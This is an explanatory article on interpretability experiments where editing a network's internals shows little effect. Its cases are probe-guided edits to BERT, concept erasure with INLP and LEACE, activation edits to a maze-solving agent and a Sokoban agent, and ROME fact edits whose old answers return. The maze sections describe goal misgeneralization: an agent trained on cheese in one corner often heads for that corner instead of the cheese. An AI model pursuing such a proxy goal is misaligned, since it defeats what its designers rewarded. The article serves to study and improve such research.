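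One version of BERT had learned to fill in missing words. In "The woman saw the boy and the dog … falling", the gap takes "was" if only the dog is falling and "were" if the boy is too. Editing BERT's representation with a nonlinear distance probe to match the parse tree of the plural reading made plural verbs more likely. Edits with depth probes had little effect.

The other version, fine-tuned to answer questions, gave smaller and less consistent results. Its answers depended more on which layer the researchers edited than on which tree they inserted. Yet the edits seemed to have worked, since the researchers could use their probes to recover the intended tree from the edited activations. Tucker, Qian and Levy concluded that this model may not use the structure their probes detected, though they acknowledged that the results could not prove it. Their evidence that the edits worked is weak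 because they checked the edits with the same probes they had used to make them.

### How an edit can miss the copy in use

*When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* (Tucker, Eisape and colleagues, 2022) explained how such a result could be a false negative. Suppose a layer writes the same information in two copies, c₁ and c₂, each equal to +1 for one tree and −1 for the other (the numbers are invented). The rest of the model uses only c₁, and its output is 2c₁. A probe can predict the tree perfectly from either copy, but suppose this one learns to read only c₂.

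To change the tree from +1 to −1, the researcher reduces the probe's error, L = (c₂ + 1)²:

1. At the start the vector is (1, 1), the probe reads +1 and the model's output is 2.
2. The gradient of L is zero for c₁, because the probe ignores it, and 2(c₂ + 1) = 4 for c₂.
3. Gradient descent therefore leaves c₁ at 1 and moves c₂ to −1.
4. The probe now reads −1, but the output is still 2.

The result is different if the probe reads the average of the two copies:

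| Probe reads | Starting gradient | Vector after the edit | Probe's reading | Model's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy 2 only | (0, 4) | (1, −1) | −1 | 2 |
| Average of both | (2, 2) | (−1, −1) | −1 | −2 |

In the first row, the copy that the model uses never changed, so later layers had nothing to repair.

Probes and models can rely on different features in real networks too. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) examines a model that judges statements true or false, and separates features that matter to both the probe and the model from those that matter only to the probe. In three worked examples, removing the shared features flipped the model's answer, while removing the probe-only features left it unchanged.

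### Measuring the overlap

To test whether BERT stores structure redundantly, Tucker and colleagues split each 768-number vector at the fourth layer into two halves and estimated the mutual information between each half and a word's depth in the tree. Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. They reported it in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

| Model | First half | Second half | Whole vector |
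|---|---|---|---|
| Missing words | 2.2 | 2.6 | 2.7 |
| Question answering | 2.7 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Natural language inference | 2.3 | 2.7 | 2.8 |

Call the halves Z₁ and Z₂, the whole vector Z and the depth D. The chain rule for mutual information is

I(Z; D) = I(Z₁; D) + I(Z₂; D given Z₁)

In the question-answering model, the whole vector carries 2.8 nats. The first half provides 2.7 of these, and the second half adds only about 0.1, although it carries 2.8 nats by itself. If the halves shared no information, the whole vector would carry at least 5.5 nats.

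The estimates come from a neural network trained to find a lower bound, and they varied by up to 0.2 nats between runs, so the 0.1 is only approximate. The overlap of 2.7 nats is much too large to be explained by this variation. But the test measures any information that helps to predict depth, possibly including the word's identity, and the split at the middle of the vector is arbitrary, so the result doesn't show that there are two clean copies of a tree.

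### Dropout probes

To get a probe that uses every copy, Tucker and colleagues trained it with dropout, which hides a random share of its inputs at each step. In the two-copy example with a dropout rate of 0.5, the best probe using one copy has an average squared error of 0.50 and the best probe using both has 0.33, so training favors a probe that uses both. They switched dropout off before using the probe to make edits, so the gradient reached all the inputs the probe had learned to use.

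In the model that fills in missing words, edits again worked with ordinary distance probes but did little with ordinary depth probes. Depth probes with a dropout rate of 0.4 also produced much larger effects, so the weak effect of the ordinary depth probes had been misleading for this model too.

One set of prompts for the question-answering model resembled "I saw the men and the women were tall. Who was tall?" At layer 2, edits with ordinary distance probes shifted the model's predictions by at most 2 percent, depending on the tree. Edits with distance probes that used a dropout rate of 0.5 shifted them by roughly 20 percent. The effects were smaller for the other two kinds of ambiguous sentence, but with depth probes every positive dropout rate produced a larger average effect than no dropout.

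The two studies used different networks, a large BERT in 2021 and a smaller one in 2022, so the later study did not overturn the null result for the original model. Its comparison of probes is still convincing, because in the smaller model ordinary probes gave small or noisy effects and dropout probes gave large ones. Training time also mattered, since without dropout the distance probe had a smaller effect after 30 passes through the data, as in 2021, than after up to 100.

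Dropout made the probes slightly less accurate at reading trees, so the gain from dropout can't come from better accuracy. A researcher who chose a probe by its accuracy would have chosen one less useful for editing.

#### A null effect that remained

Even with dropout probes, Tucker and colleagues found almost no effect in two models trained for natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. One of the models had extra training on examples designed to discourage shortcuts. On ambiguous prompts, both models always answered that the second sentence followed, and no edit shifted their predictions by more than 1 percent.

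This is better evidence against the use of structure than the 2021 result, since the same kind of edit had worked on other BERT models. It is still limited, because a model that gives the same answer to every prompt may be too confident for an edit to have a visible effect. The researchers also tried writing the correct tree into the models' representations of unambiguous sentences. The model without the extra training stayed at 50 percent accuracy, which suggests it wasn't using the tree. The model with the extra training was already at 99 percent, so it had almost no room to improve.

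*What Would Falsify It?* (2026), a proposed standard of evidence for claims about a model's internal mechanisms, recommends reporting a negative result like this only as "not established". Such a result comes from one edit, at one place and strength, and the model may have other pathways that the edit didn't affect.

### Removing a concept from a layer

Instead of changing every copy, a researcher can try to delete the concept from the layer. A common method is iterative nullspace projection, or INLP, which *Null It Out* (2020) introduced:

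1. Train a linear classifier to predict the concept from the activations.
2. Project the activations so that the directions the classifier used become zero.
3. Train a new classifier on what remains, and repeat until none does better than always guessing the most common class.

In the two-copy example, the first round might delete only copy 2, but the second would find copy 1 and delete that too. The drawback is that these rounds can also delete a lot of other information. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used INLP to remove the grammatical relation of each word from BERT's last layer, which meant removing 738 of the 768 dimensions. The model's accuracy at predicting words fell from 94 to 7 percent. Removing 738 random directions instead lowered it to 12 percent, so we can learn little about grammar from most of that fall.

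*LEACE* (2023) presents a method that avoids this repetition. It relies on a theorem that no linear predictor can beat a constant guess exactly when every class has the same average vector. LEACE makes the averages equal with the smallest possible change to the activations:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here x is the activation vector and μ is its average. W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, P keeps only the directions correlated with the concept, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. For a concept with two values, this removes at most one direction, as *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes. One direction is enough in the two-copy example because the class averages are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), so the direction between them covers both copies.

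#### What the guarantee leaves out

The theorem is about convex losses, the error scores that researchers usually minimize when they train linear classifiers. The classes can still differ after LEACE. Suppose one class takes the values −1, −1, −1 and 3 equally often, and the other is always 0. Both averages are 0, so LEACE would change nothing, but a cutoff at −0.5 would classify seven out of eight examples correctly if the classes were the same size. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* points out that a linear score can also still rank one group above another when their averages match.

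Later layers are also nonlinear, so they can use information that no linear classifier detects. Elazar and colleagues removed part-of-speech information at one layer, then trained new probes on later layers to measure how much came back. When the words were visible, removal at any of the first seven layers lowered the later probes' accuracy by only 6 to 13 percentage points. When BERT had to infer a hidden word, removal at the second layer left later probes with 33 to 42 percent accuracy, not far above the 32 percent achieved by always guessing the most common class. The results probably differ because a visible word largely determines its own part of speech, so later layers could derive it again from what remained of the word.

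LEACE has to allow for this recovery. Erasing a concept at one layer changes the activations at all later layers, so erasers fitted to the intact model may no longer match them. *LEACE* therefore introduces concept scrubbing, which erases the concept at one layer before running the next and fitting its eraser. Scrubbing parts of speech from the language model LLaMA 7B raised its prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while removing random directions left it at 0.69. An older erasure method raised the error to 3.24 bits, which *LEACE* attributes to damage to other features.

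### False negatives in recent removal tests

Many researchers delete only the single direction that a probe has found. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) uses the same two-copy argument to show that finding no effect from this deletion can mean very little. Jiang trained small networks on tasks such as tracking whether a string so far contains an odd or even number of ones, deleted the probe's direction, and then trained a new probe on the same layer. In 58 of 60 runs, the new probe's accuracy was within two percentage points of the original's, so the deletion had removed almost no information.

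On this task and one that involved tracking the order of rearranged items, deleting one direction reduced the networks' accuracy above chance by at most 4.9 percent. INLP reduced it by 78 to 98 percent in nine of ten combinations of task and network. Removing the same number of random directions reduced it by at most 4 percent, so the networks had depended on the information that INLP removed.

A null effect can be misleading even when linear erasure succeeds. In one of Jiang's runs, a new probe scored 51.4 percent after the erasure, close to the 50 percent expected by chance, but the network still solved the task. Jiang had edited the last layer, so the network could get the answer only from the edited vector. The information presumably survived in a form the linear probe missed.

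Poorly targeted removal can also hide a real effect by making the random control just as damaging. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated some of the BERT experiments in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*. Removing grammatical relations with INLP reduced accuracy to 8.7 percent, but removing as many random directions reduced it to 4.7 percent, so the test gave no evidence that the model used the relations. LEACE, a more precise method, revealed a modest effect. It reduced accuracy from 94.1 to 86.8 percent, compared with 93.7 percent for its random control.

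Training a new probe is an easy check, but it can mislead when a researcher flips a representation instead of deleting it. In the two-copy example, the edit changes copy 2 from s to −s. A new probe trained to recover the original s could do so by reversing the sign of copy 2, so it would succeed even if the edit had changed every copy. Setting all the examples to the same state avoids this, because any trace of the original state must then come from something the edit missed.

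### Does a broader edit change too much?

The main objection to dropout probes is that they spread an edit over every dimension that carries information about structure, and those dimensions probably carry other information too. If the output then changes, the cause may be damage to that other information. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) raises this problem for powerful edits in general, including the gradient method of Tucker, Qian and Levy.

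*Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing* (2023) tested edits guided by nonlinear probes in a model whose correct answers were known. The edits changed the model's answers, but not to the ones the new values implied. Edits to a variable that should have been irrelevant also changed the answers. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes how an edit can activate "hidden pathways", parts of a network that are inactive on natural inputs. A model might then seem to use a representation through a pathway that it never normally uses.

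Tucker and colleagues also used edits to help the question-answering model. They gave it prompts such as "The person saw the keys by the cabinet which was green. What was green?", where "was" shows that the answer is the cabinet. Writing the correct tree into the activations at layer 4 made the model's answers more accurate, and probes with dropout usually helped more. This is the strongest evidence that the edits don't just do random damage, which would be unlikely to improve accuracy. Accuracy declined again with the highest dropout rates and the strongest edits, perhaps because the activations no longer resembled those the model normally produces.

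Editing both copies can also be more natural than editing one. In the two-copy example, editing one copy produces (1, −1), which no sentence would produce. Editing both produces (−1, −1), which is what the other tree would produce.

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, tried to measure the tradeoff directly. They edited BERT's representation of whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural, then used separately trained probes to score each editing method from 0 to 1 for completeness and selectivity. Completeness is how fully the edit changes the intended property, and selectivity is how well it preserves another one, here whether a nearby noun is singular or plural. At the last layer, one gradient method scored 0.89 for completeness but only 0.40 for selectivity, while INLP scored 0.33 for completeness and 0.78 for selectivity. False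 negatives are more likely to come from low completeness, and false positives from low selectivity.

Gradient edits worked best at layers 1 to 9, where they gave a better balance than any other method tested. This partly answers the objection, because Tucker and colleagues also found that earlier layers usually responded most to their edits. But Canby and colleagues did not test dropout probes, and they checked only one property the edit was meant to leave unchanged.

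Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, edit activations without using a probe. They follow the gradient of the model's own output, changing the activations in whatever direction makes "are" more likely than "is". Such an edit necessarily changes the copy the model uses, but it can't test whether the model uses the subject's number, because the method accepts any direction that changes the verb, whether or not that direction represents number.

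## A maze-solving agent with many copies of the goal's location

In BERT, an edit could miss a second copy of a sentence's structure. A maze-solving agent has at least eleven copies of a goal's location, and the experiments on it are the closest real counterpart to the coin example. Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained the agent for *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) to study how a network can learn a different goal from the one its designers rewarded. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues then examined and edited the agent's activations in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*.

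The agent is a mouse in a maze of up to 25 by 25 squares. At each step, a network with 15 convolutional layers and 3.5 million parameters takes in a picture of the whole maze and assigns a probability to each of five actions: up, down, left, right or staying put. It has no memory of earlier steps. In training, the mouse earned a reward only by reaching a piece of cheese, which was always in the 5-by-5 block at the top right. Heading for the cheese and heading for the top-right corner therefore led to nearly the same place.

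### Cheese or corner

When the cheese can be anywhere, the agent sometimes goes to the cheese, sometimes to the corner and occasionally to neither. Mini and colleagues focused on mazes with a decision square, where the paths to the cheese and the corner split. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4 percent of about 5,200 such mazes where the cheese was outside the training block.

Three distances predicted with 82.4 percent accuracy whether the agent would go to the cheese. It was more likely to do so if the cheese was closer to the corner, fewer steps from the decision square, or closer to that square in a straight line. The straight-line distance mattered even after the researchers controlled for the number of steps, although only the number of steps affects how soon the agent gets its reward.

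Whether the agent pursues the cheese depends on where the cheese is, which complicates any test that moves it. If an edit puts the represented cheese at the bottom right and the agent walks to the top right, the edit may still have worked, because the agent often ignores real cheese at the bottom right too. In Mini and colleagues' examples, edits that placed the cheese near the top-right corner redirected the agent, but most edits that placed it at the bottom right sent the agent to the top-right corner.

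For some agents, a null effect would correctly indicate that the cheese is not their goal. When Langosco and colleagues trained an agent with the cheese always in the corner itself, it ignored cheese placed elsewhere. Even a complete edit to that agent's representation of the cheese should not redirect it.

### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

The activations of a convolutional layer form a stack of grids, called channels, in which each position corresponds to a part of the picture. About halfway through this network there are 128 channels of 16 by 16, or 32,768 activations. Mini and colleagues moved the cheese around and found eleven channels in which a patch of positive values moved with it. They picked these channels by eye, so there may be others in which the pattern is harder to see.

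Each block of layers in this network reads only the previous block's output, so everything the later layers receive about the maze passes through these 128 channels. Later layers can't recompute the cheese's location from unedited positions, as Othello-GPT's later layers could do for the board. If the old location survives an edit at this layer, it must be in the part of the layer that the researchers didn't edit. The network receives a new image of the maze at every step, so the researchers had to repeat their edits each time.

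The eleven channels are not fully interchangeable. According to the longer online version of *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, setting channel 55 to zero slightly but consistently weakened the agent's tendency to seek the cheese, as one would expect if other channels still carried the cheese's location. Raising one activation in channel 88 had much the same effect on behavior as raising one in channel 55. Raising one in channel 42 seemed to have an effect only in certain parts of the maze, and a separate analysis suggested that later layers use channels 42 and 55 very differently.

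Other agents may not have channels that are this easy to interpret. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* describes a follow-up on an agent with several kinds of target, in which no channel specialized in a single kind. Adding the same number to every activation in one channel still completely redirected the agent, so an agent can be easy to steer even when its representation of the goal is hard to find.

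### Swapping in activations from another maze

If the eleven channels affect behavior only by encoding where the cheese is, replacing their activations with those from another maze should not change the agent's behavior as long as the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. If the cheese is somewhere else in the second maze, the agent should behave as though the cheese had moved there.

Mini and colleagues tried this at the decision squares of 200 mazes. The agent's most probable action changed in 40 percent of cases when the replacements came from mazes with the cheese elsewhere, and in 11 percent when the cheese was in the same place. This difference is good evidence that the channels influence the agent through the cheese's location. But they also carry something else that affects its actions, because if only the cheese's location mattered, the 11 percent would be zero.

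In the other 60 percent of cases, moving the represented cheese left the top action unchanged. There are at least three possible reasons:

- The new location may lie in the same direction from the decision square as the old one.
- The agent may have been heading for the corner already, and may care as little about the cheese in its new place.
- The other 117 channels may still encode the real cheese.

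Only the third involves a redundant copy. To find out how much it contributes, researchers could move the real cheese to the same new locations and count how often the top action changes. If it also changed in about 40 percent of cases, the eleven channels would account for nearly all of the cheese's influence on these decisions, but if it changed in 80 percent, much of that influence would run through other channels.

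An appendix reports a weaker result. For every open square in 30 mazes, the researchers measured how much the replacement changed the agent's action probabilities, and compared the eleven channels with eleven others chosen at random:

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| Eleven random channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

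Moving the cheese increased the effect only for the cheese-tracking channels, which supports the hypothesis. But most of those channels' 1.26 percent effect appears even when the cheese doesn't move, so much of it is unrelated to the cheese's location. Mini and colleagues acknowledge that the numbers are weaker than they would expect if the hypothesis were entirely accurate. They add that they may have picked channels with an unusually large influence on behavior, which would make the random channels a poor control.

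The test's design probably explains some of the weakness. It averages over all open squares, and in a corridor the best action is often the same wherever the cheese is, so a few reversed decisions hardly affect the average. The procedure also appears to draw a separate replacement maze for each channel. If so, the eleven channels in the random condition would have indicated up to eleven different locations, leaving the agent with no single new location to walk to.

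### How far an edit can redirect the agent

Mini and colleagues also tried to steer the mouse toward a chosen square by changing one of 32,768 activations. In channel 55, they raised the activation at that square's grid position to +5.5. The mouse often went toward the square and ignored the real cheese. The edit worked best for squares near the route from the bottom-left start to the top-right corner.

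To measure this, they used a score called the normalized path probability. The mazes have no loops, so there is only one direct path from the start to any square. If the path has t steps and the agent takes the correct action at each with probabilities p₁ to pₜ, the score is

P = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₜ)^(1/t)

This is the geometric mean of the step probabilities. An agent that takes the right action with probability 0.9 at every step scores 0.9, whether the path has five steps or fifty. Without the root, distant squares would score lower simply because their paths have more steps.

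The drawback is that a long path can score well even when the agent will probably take a wrong turn. Suppose a path has 20 steps, and the agent takes the right action with probability 0.99 at 19 of them but only 0.01 at one fork. It follows the whole path less than 1 percent of the time, yet the score is 0.79. The score is therefore not the chance that the mouse reaches the square.

For the main comparison, the researchers removed the cheese and targeted every open square in turn. In 13-by-13 mazes, editing one activation in channel 55 gave an average score of 0.647, and editing one activation in each of the eleven channels raised it to 0.695. Placing real cheese on the target square did better still. However, the paper shows the results for real cheese and for the unedited network only as heatmaps, without averages, so readers can't calculate what share of the real cheese's effect the edits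 reproduced.

An appendix gives evidence that the improvement from one channel to eleven was not simply due to a stronger edit, since editing several channels beat editing one even when the single-channel edits were larger. This is consistent with a network that combines several partial sources of information about the goal.

#### What the remaining gap means

Because real cheese drew the agent more effectively than the edits did, Mini and colleagues infer that the network has cheese-tracking circuits beyond the eleven channels. This is plausible, especially since they chose the channels by eye. But the edited runs had no cheese in the maze, so the other channels held no old location that could pull the agent back, and at most they did not encode the new one.

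The edits may also have imitated cheese poorly. Real cheese produces a pattern in each channel, with its own shape and strength. The eleven-channel edit changed only one activation per channel, using the same value, +1.0, in all of them. It also marked position coarsely, because the 16-by-16 grid covers 25 by 25 squares. A 13-by-13 maze therefore spans only about eight activations in each direction, and two neighboring squares can share an activation even if a wall separates them. Real cheese can indicate a position more precisely through the relative values of several activations.

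A researcher could test these explanations by replacing the eleven channels' activations with their complete natural activations from the same maze with cheese on the target square. If the agent then did as well as with real cheese, the hand-made pattern would explain the earlier shortfall without assuming further circuits. The reverse experiment would replace the activations of the other 117 channels and leave the eleven alone. If that redirected the agent, the 117 channels would have to contain another usable copy of the goal's location.

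### Two vectors that worked in only one direction

Another kind of edit produced the clearest null effects. Mini and colleagues ran the network on the same maze with and without cheese, with the mouse at its starting square both times. The cheese vector is the difference between the two sets of activations. Subtracting it at every step made the agent much less likely to turn toward the cheese at the decision squares of 100 mazes, and in many mazes the agent behaved as if the cheese were not there. But adding the vector did not make the agent seek the cheese more.

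They also built a top-right vector. The appendix defines it as the activations for a maze with a path added to the extreme top-right square, minus the activations for the original maze. (The formula in the main text reverses the order and includes the cheese in only one of the two mazes, which doesn't fit the reported effects.) Adding this vector made the agent more likely to head for the corner, but subtracting it did not make the agent less likely to do so.

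These two failures look like opposites, but they have the same form. Let A be the activations for the maze the mouse is actually in, and B those for the comparison maze. Then:

| | Cheese vector, A − B | Top-right vector, B − A |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison maze | No cheese | Path to the extreme corner |
| Edit that worked | Subtracting: A − (A − B) = B | Adding: A + (B − A) = B |
| Edit that did nothing | Adding: A + (A − B) = 2A − B | Subtracting: A − (B − A) = 2A − B |

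The edits that worked gave the network activations that a possible maze would produce, while those that failed moved the activations in the opposite direction, to values that might not occur in any maze. If an activation is 0 without cheese and 3 with it, subtracting the vector from 3 gives 0 and adding it gives 6. Later layers that depend only on whether there is cheese at a location may respond to 6 as they do to 3. This arithmetic is exact only at the starting square, because the researchers computed each vector there and reused it throughout the maze.

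#### Four readings of each failure

The effects of the opposite edits suggest that the agent seeks both the cheese and the corner. The unedited agent's behavior also suggests this, because it often reaches either place. It would therefore be a mistake to conclude from the first result that the agent doesn't seek the cheese, or from the second that it doesn't seek the corner.

*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, a follow-up on the same network, gives more direct evidence of a pull toward the corner. In the last convolutional layer, a high total in channel 121 makes the mouse go up. When the cheese is outside the block where it was placed during training, this channel often points along the path to the corner instead of the path to the cheese. In 1,000 mazes with the cheese at the bottom right, setting the channel to zero raised the share of mazes in which the mouse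 found the cheese from 40 to 52 percent. So the pull toward the corner can be weakened, even though subtracting the top-right vector did not weaken it.

The online version of *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* suggests **saturation** as an explanation for the cheese vector. The network already registers the cheese, so strengthening that signal may add nothing. The same reasoning applies to subtracting the top-right vector, because the original maze already lacks the added path and there is nothing to remove.

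To test this, a researcher could apply each vector in small steps, from full subtraction to full addition. If the response is saturated, the agent's behavior should change on one side of zero and level off on the other. The test should use mazes where the agent is undecided, because an agent that already goes to the cheese with near certainty can't become much more likely to do so. Mini and colleagues tried other multiples of both vectors and found no appreciable difference. Random numbers of similar magnitude made the agent's behavior incoherent, so the network does respond to some changes of this size.

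**Another copy** of the goal's location is the least likely explanation for the two failures. Both vectors cover all 128 channels at a layer that all information about the maze must pass through, so they should reach every copy there. However, a vector computed at the starting square could miss a copy that changes as the mouse moves. Recomputing the vector at every square would show whether this happened.

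**The vector may be the wrong one.** The cheese vector is the difference in activations between mazes with and without visible cheese, which may not match how strongly the cheese attracts the agent. The top-right vector is the difference in activations with and without an open path to the top-right corner. Adding either vector may change how the agent represents its surroundings without changing its preferences. To look for a preference, a researcher could compare mazes where the agent chose the cheese with similar mazes where it chose the corner, keeping both visible in every maze. If adding the resulting vector increased cheese-seeking, the original vector was the wrong one.

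Saturation and a wrong vector are compatible explanations, and together they account for the two failures well. The agent's behavior changes when an edit makes it register a different maze, and exaggerating the maze it is already in does not do that.

### Editing a plan in Sokoban

The maze agent keeps no memory from one image to the next, so it has no earlier plan to return to. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) edited an agent that does have one. This agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8-by-8 board. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

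The network has three recurrent layers, each with a memory of 32 numbers for every square of the board. It updates these memories three times before each move. Bush and colleagues applied linear probes to the memories and could predict the direction from which the agent would next step onto a square, or that it never would. They could also predict the direction in which it would next push a box off a square. The predictions for all the squares together form a plan. They were about equally accurate in all three layers.

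The researchers then built 200 levels in which the agent could walk either a short or a long way to the boxes, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. Unedited, it chose the short one. To change the plan, they used the probes' own directions:

1. At every time step, they added the direction for "never" to the memory of each square on the short route.
2. They added the direction for the desired move to one square at the start of the long route, and stopped once the agent had made that move.
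3. They counted a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route.

They edited one layer at a time, and repeated the experiment with random vectors of similar size:

| Layer edited | Agent's path | Random vectors | Box's route | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Behavior usually followed the edit even though the other two layers also held the plan. One likely reason is that the layers exchange information several times per move, so an edit repeated at every step has time to spread. Random vectors sometimes worked too, and their success rates had standard deviations of up to 38 percentage points. The high scores for the agent's path are still convincing, but the 56 percent for box routes at layer 1 is less so.

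The strength of the edit mattered, as it did in Othello and chess. Weak edits barely changed the plan, while very strong ones seemed to push the activations outside their normal range. Leaving out the "never" edits also reduced the success rate, especially for the agent's own path, so writing in a new plan was often not enough while the old one remained.

#### A null effect at one layer

Another set of levels shows how much a null effect can depend on where the edit is made. In these 200 levels, the obvious first push blocks a corridor that the agent needs later, and the unedited agent failed them all. Bush and colleagues helped it solve many of them by editing its plan. At layer 2, editing the agent's planned path worked very well, but editing the box's planned route did no better than random vectors. At layer 3, editing the box's route was much more effective than editing the agent's path.

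Box edits at layer 2 succeeded in 73 percent of the earlier levels, but a researcher who tried only that layer in the later ones might have concluded that the agent's representation of box routes doesn't influence its moves. Bush and colleagues suggest that, at layer 2 or just after it, the network checks its planned moves for conflicts, which would explain why an edit to the agent's path takes effect at layer 2.

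#### Does the old plan come back?

The experiments don't show whether the agent would have returned to its old plan, because the researchers kept suppressing the short route until the episode ended. After four steps, the probes showed the agent planning to take the long route, including squares that nobody had edited, so the agent had extended the new plan by itself.

The agent's behavior when the board changes suggests that it might either undo an edit to its route or keep the edited route after the editing stops. When Bush and colleagues added a wall across a planned route, the agent detected the change within a few steps and found another way, so it can use the current board to revise a plan. When they removed a wall to open a shorter route, the agent sometimes switched to it and sometimes kept its old plan. They conjecture that it may treat some routes as complete and stop searching.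 If so, an edited route might last even with a better one still available.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found a mechanism that could produce both results. They studied a separately trained network of the same design and identified 59 of its 96 memory channels as carrying the plan. At each square, channels for different directions suppress each other, and a slightly stronger direction soon silences the rest. The existing plan would therefore silence a weak edit, while a strong enough edit would silence the plan and need no further support.

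Here too, the many channels are only partly redundant. Some hold moves up to about 10 steps ahead and others hold moves 10 to 50 steps ahead, which allows the network to plan two different pushes from the same square. Once the agent has made the first push, the second moves from the long-term channel to a short-term one. An edit to the short-term channels alone might therefore last only until the long-term channels refilled them, though Taufeeque and colleagues did not test this.

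To test what happens when the agent loses its stored plan, they erased the values that the 59 channels had carried over from the previous step and let the network recompute them from the board and the remaining channels. The share of levels solved fell by 57.6 percent, compared with 10.5 percent when they did the same to the other 37 channels. The agent depends heavily on its stored plan, but it still solved more than two-fifths as many levels as before, so it can often work out enough of a plan again to solve the level.

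The same study shows how the choice of vector may cause a plan edit to fail. Directly editing the box-movement channels changed the agent's next move as intended in 86.3 percent of cases, and editing with a probe for box movements did so in 82.5 percent. For the agent's own movements, the figures were 53.2 and 20.7 percent. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that the probes also give weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. Even the direct edits to agent movements often failed, because those channels matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the test included moves when it was. An earlier study of this network, *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), likewise found that only the probe for box directions strongly affected behavior and that most probes had little effect.

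One small experiment comes close to testing whether a plan survives without repeated edits. Taufeeque and colleagues wrote two unfinished routes for a box into the network's starting memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7. When both were two squares short of complete, the network finished the longer route and discarded the shorter. When the longer route was three squares short and the shorter was two, the network finished the shorter one instead. A plan that researchers write in once can therefore last and guide the agent, at least in this one level. But the agent had not yet formed its own plan, so the experiment could not show whether an old plan would return. To test that, researchers would have to let the agent settle on the short route, switch it to the long one for a few steps, and stop editing before the agent reaches the point where the routes separate.

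## Edited facts in language models, and the old answer that returns

An edit to a network's weights changes the network permanently, unlike the edits to activations in BERT and the Sokoban agent. Most research on weight edits concerns facts that a language model learned in training. An edited model often gives the new answer to a direct question but the old one in a slightly different context.

### Rewriting one fact in one layer

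GPT-2 XL completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which can make the model answer "Paris" instead by altering a single MLP layer.

They looked for the right layer with causal tracing, another test that restores parts of a corrupted run. They corrupted the run by adding noise to the subject's token vectors, which lowered the right answer's probability by an average of 18.6 percentage points over 1,000 statements. Restoring the residual stream only at layer 15 of the subject's last token recovered 8.7 of those points. Near that location, restoring MLP outputs helped much more than restoring attention outputs.

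ROME treats the MLP's second weight matrix, W, as a lookup table. The input is a key that identifies the subject, and the output is a value containing what the layer recalls about it. The edit takes three steps:

1. Find the key k for "Space Needle" by averaging the layer's activations at the subject's last token, with 50 different short, random texts in front of it.
2. Search for a value v that makes the model answer "Paris" when the layer outputs it, but hardly changes how the model continues "Space Needle is a".
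3. Change the matrix so that k retrieves v:

W′ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

Here C summarizes the keys that occur in Wikipedia text, and including it limits the damage to other facts. For any key x, the edited layer outputs

W′x = Wx + s(v − Wk), where s = kᵀC⁻¹x / kᵀC⁻¹k

If x equals k, s is 1 and the output is exactly v. For an unrelated subject, s should be close to 0, so the output barely changes. ROME doesn't change any other weights, so anything other layers store about Seattle is still there.

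### When the old answer returns

Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, call an edit superficial if the model gives the new answer to the plain prompt but returns to the old one when certain text is added before the prompt. For example, they edited LLaMA3-8B-Instruct to name Donald Trump instead of Joe Biden as US president. When the prompt began with "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?", the model answered "Joe Biden" again.

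They tested up to seven editing methods on this model and two Qwen2.5 models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters. The facts came from two standard datasets, CounterFact and ZsRE. Before each prompt they placed a Wikipedia summary of the old answer, the old answer repeated several times, or a question containing it. The table shows how often LLaMA3 then gave the old answer on CounterFact:

| Editing method | Wikipedia summary | Repetition | Question |
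|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 55% | 62% | 38% |
| MEMIT | 53% | 40% | 37% |
| AlphaEdit | 73% | 68% | 35% |
| MEND | 35% | 34% | 34% |

MEMIT is a version of ROME that spreads the change over several layers, and AlphaEdit is a later method of the same kind. With all four methods, the edited model ranked the new answer above the old one on at least 98 percent of the plain prompts.

Xie and colleagues kept only the prompts that had brought back the old answer after an edit with ROME, MEMIT or MEND, so these figures don't show how often edits fail in general. They didn't select prompts this way for AlphaEdit, but models edited with it still gave the old answer on most of the prompts with summaries or repetition.

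#### Early states and late heads

Xie and colleagues tested what the added text does by running the edited model on the plain prompt and replacing the residual stream at one token and layer with its value from the run with added text. At the subject's last token, replacing it in the earlier layers made the new answer less likely. With the added text, the new answer was also harder to read from the residual stream there, but it still ranked above the old answer. So the early layers help explain why the new answer weakens, but they don't seem to supply the old one.

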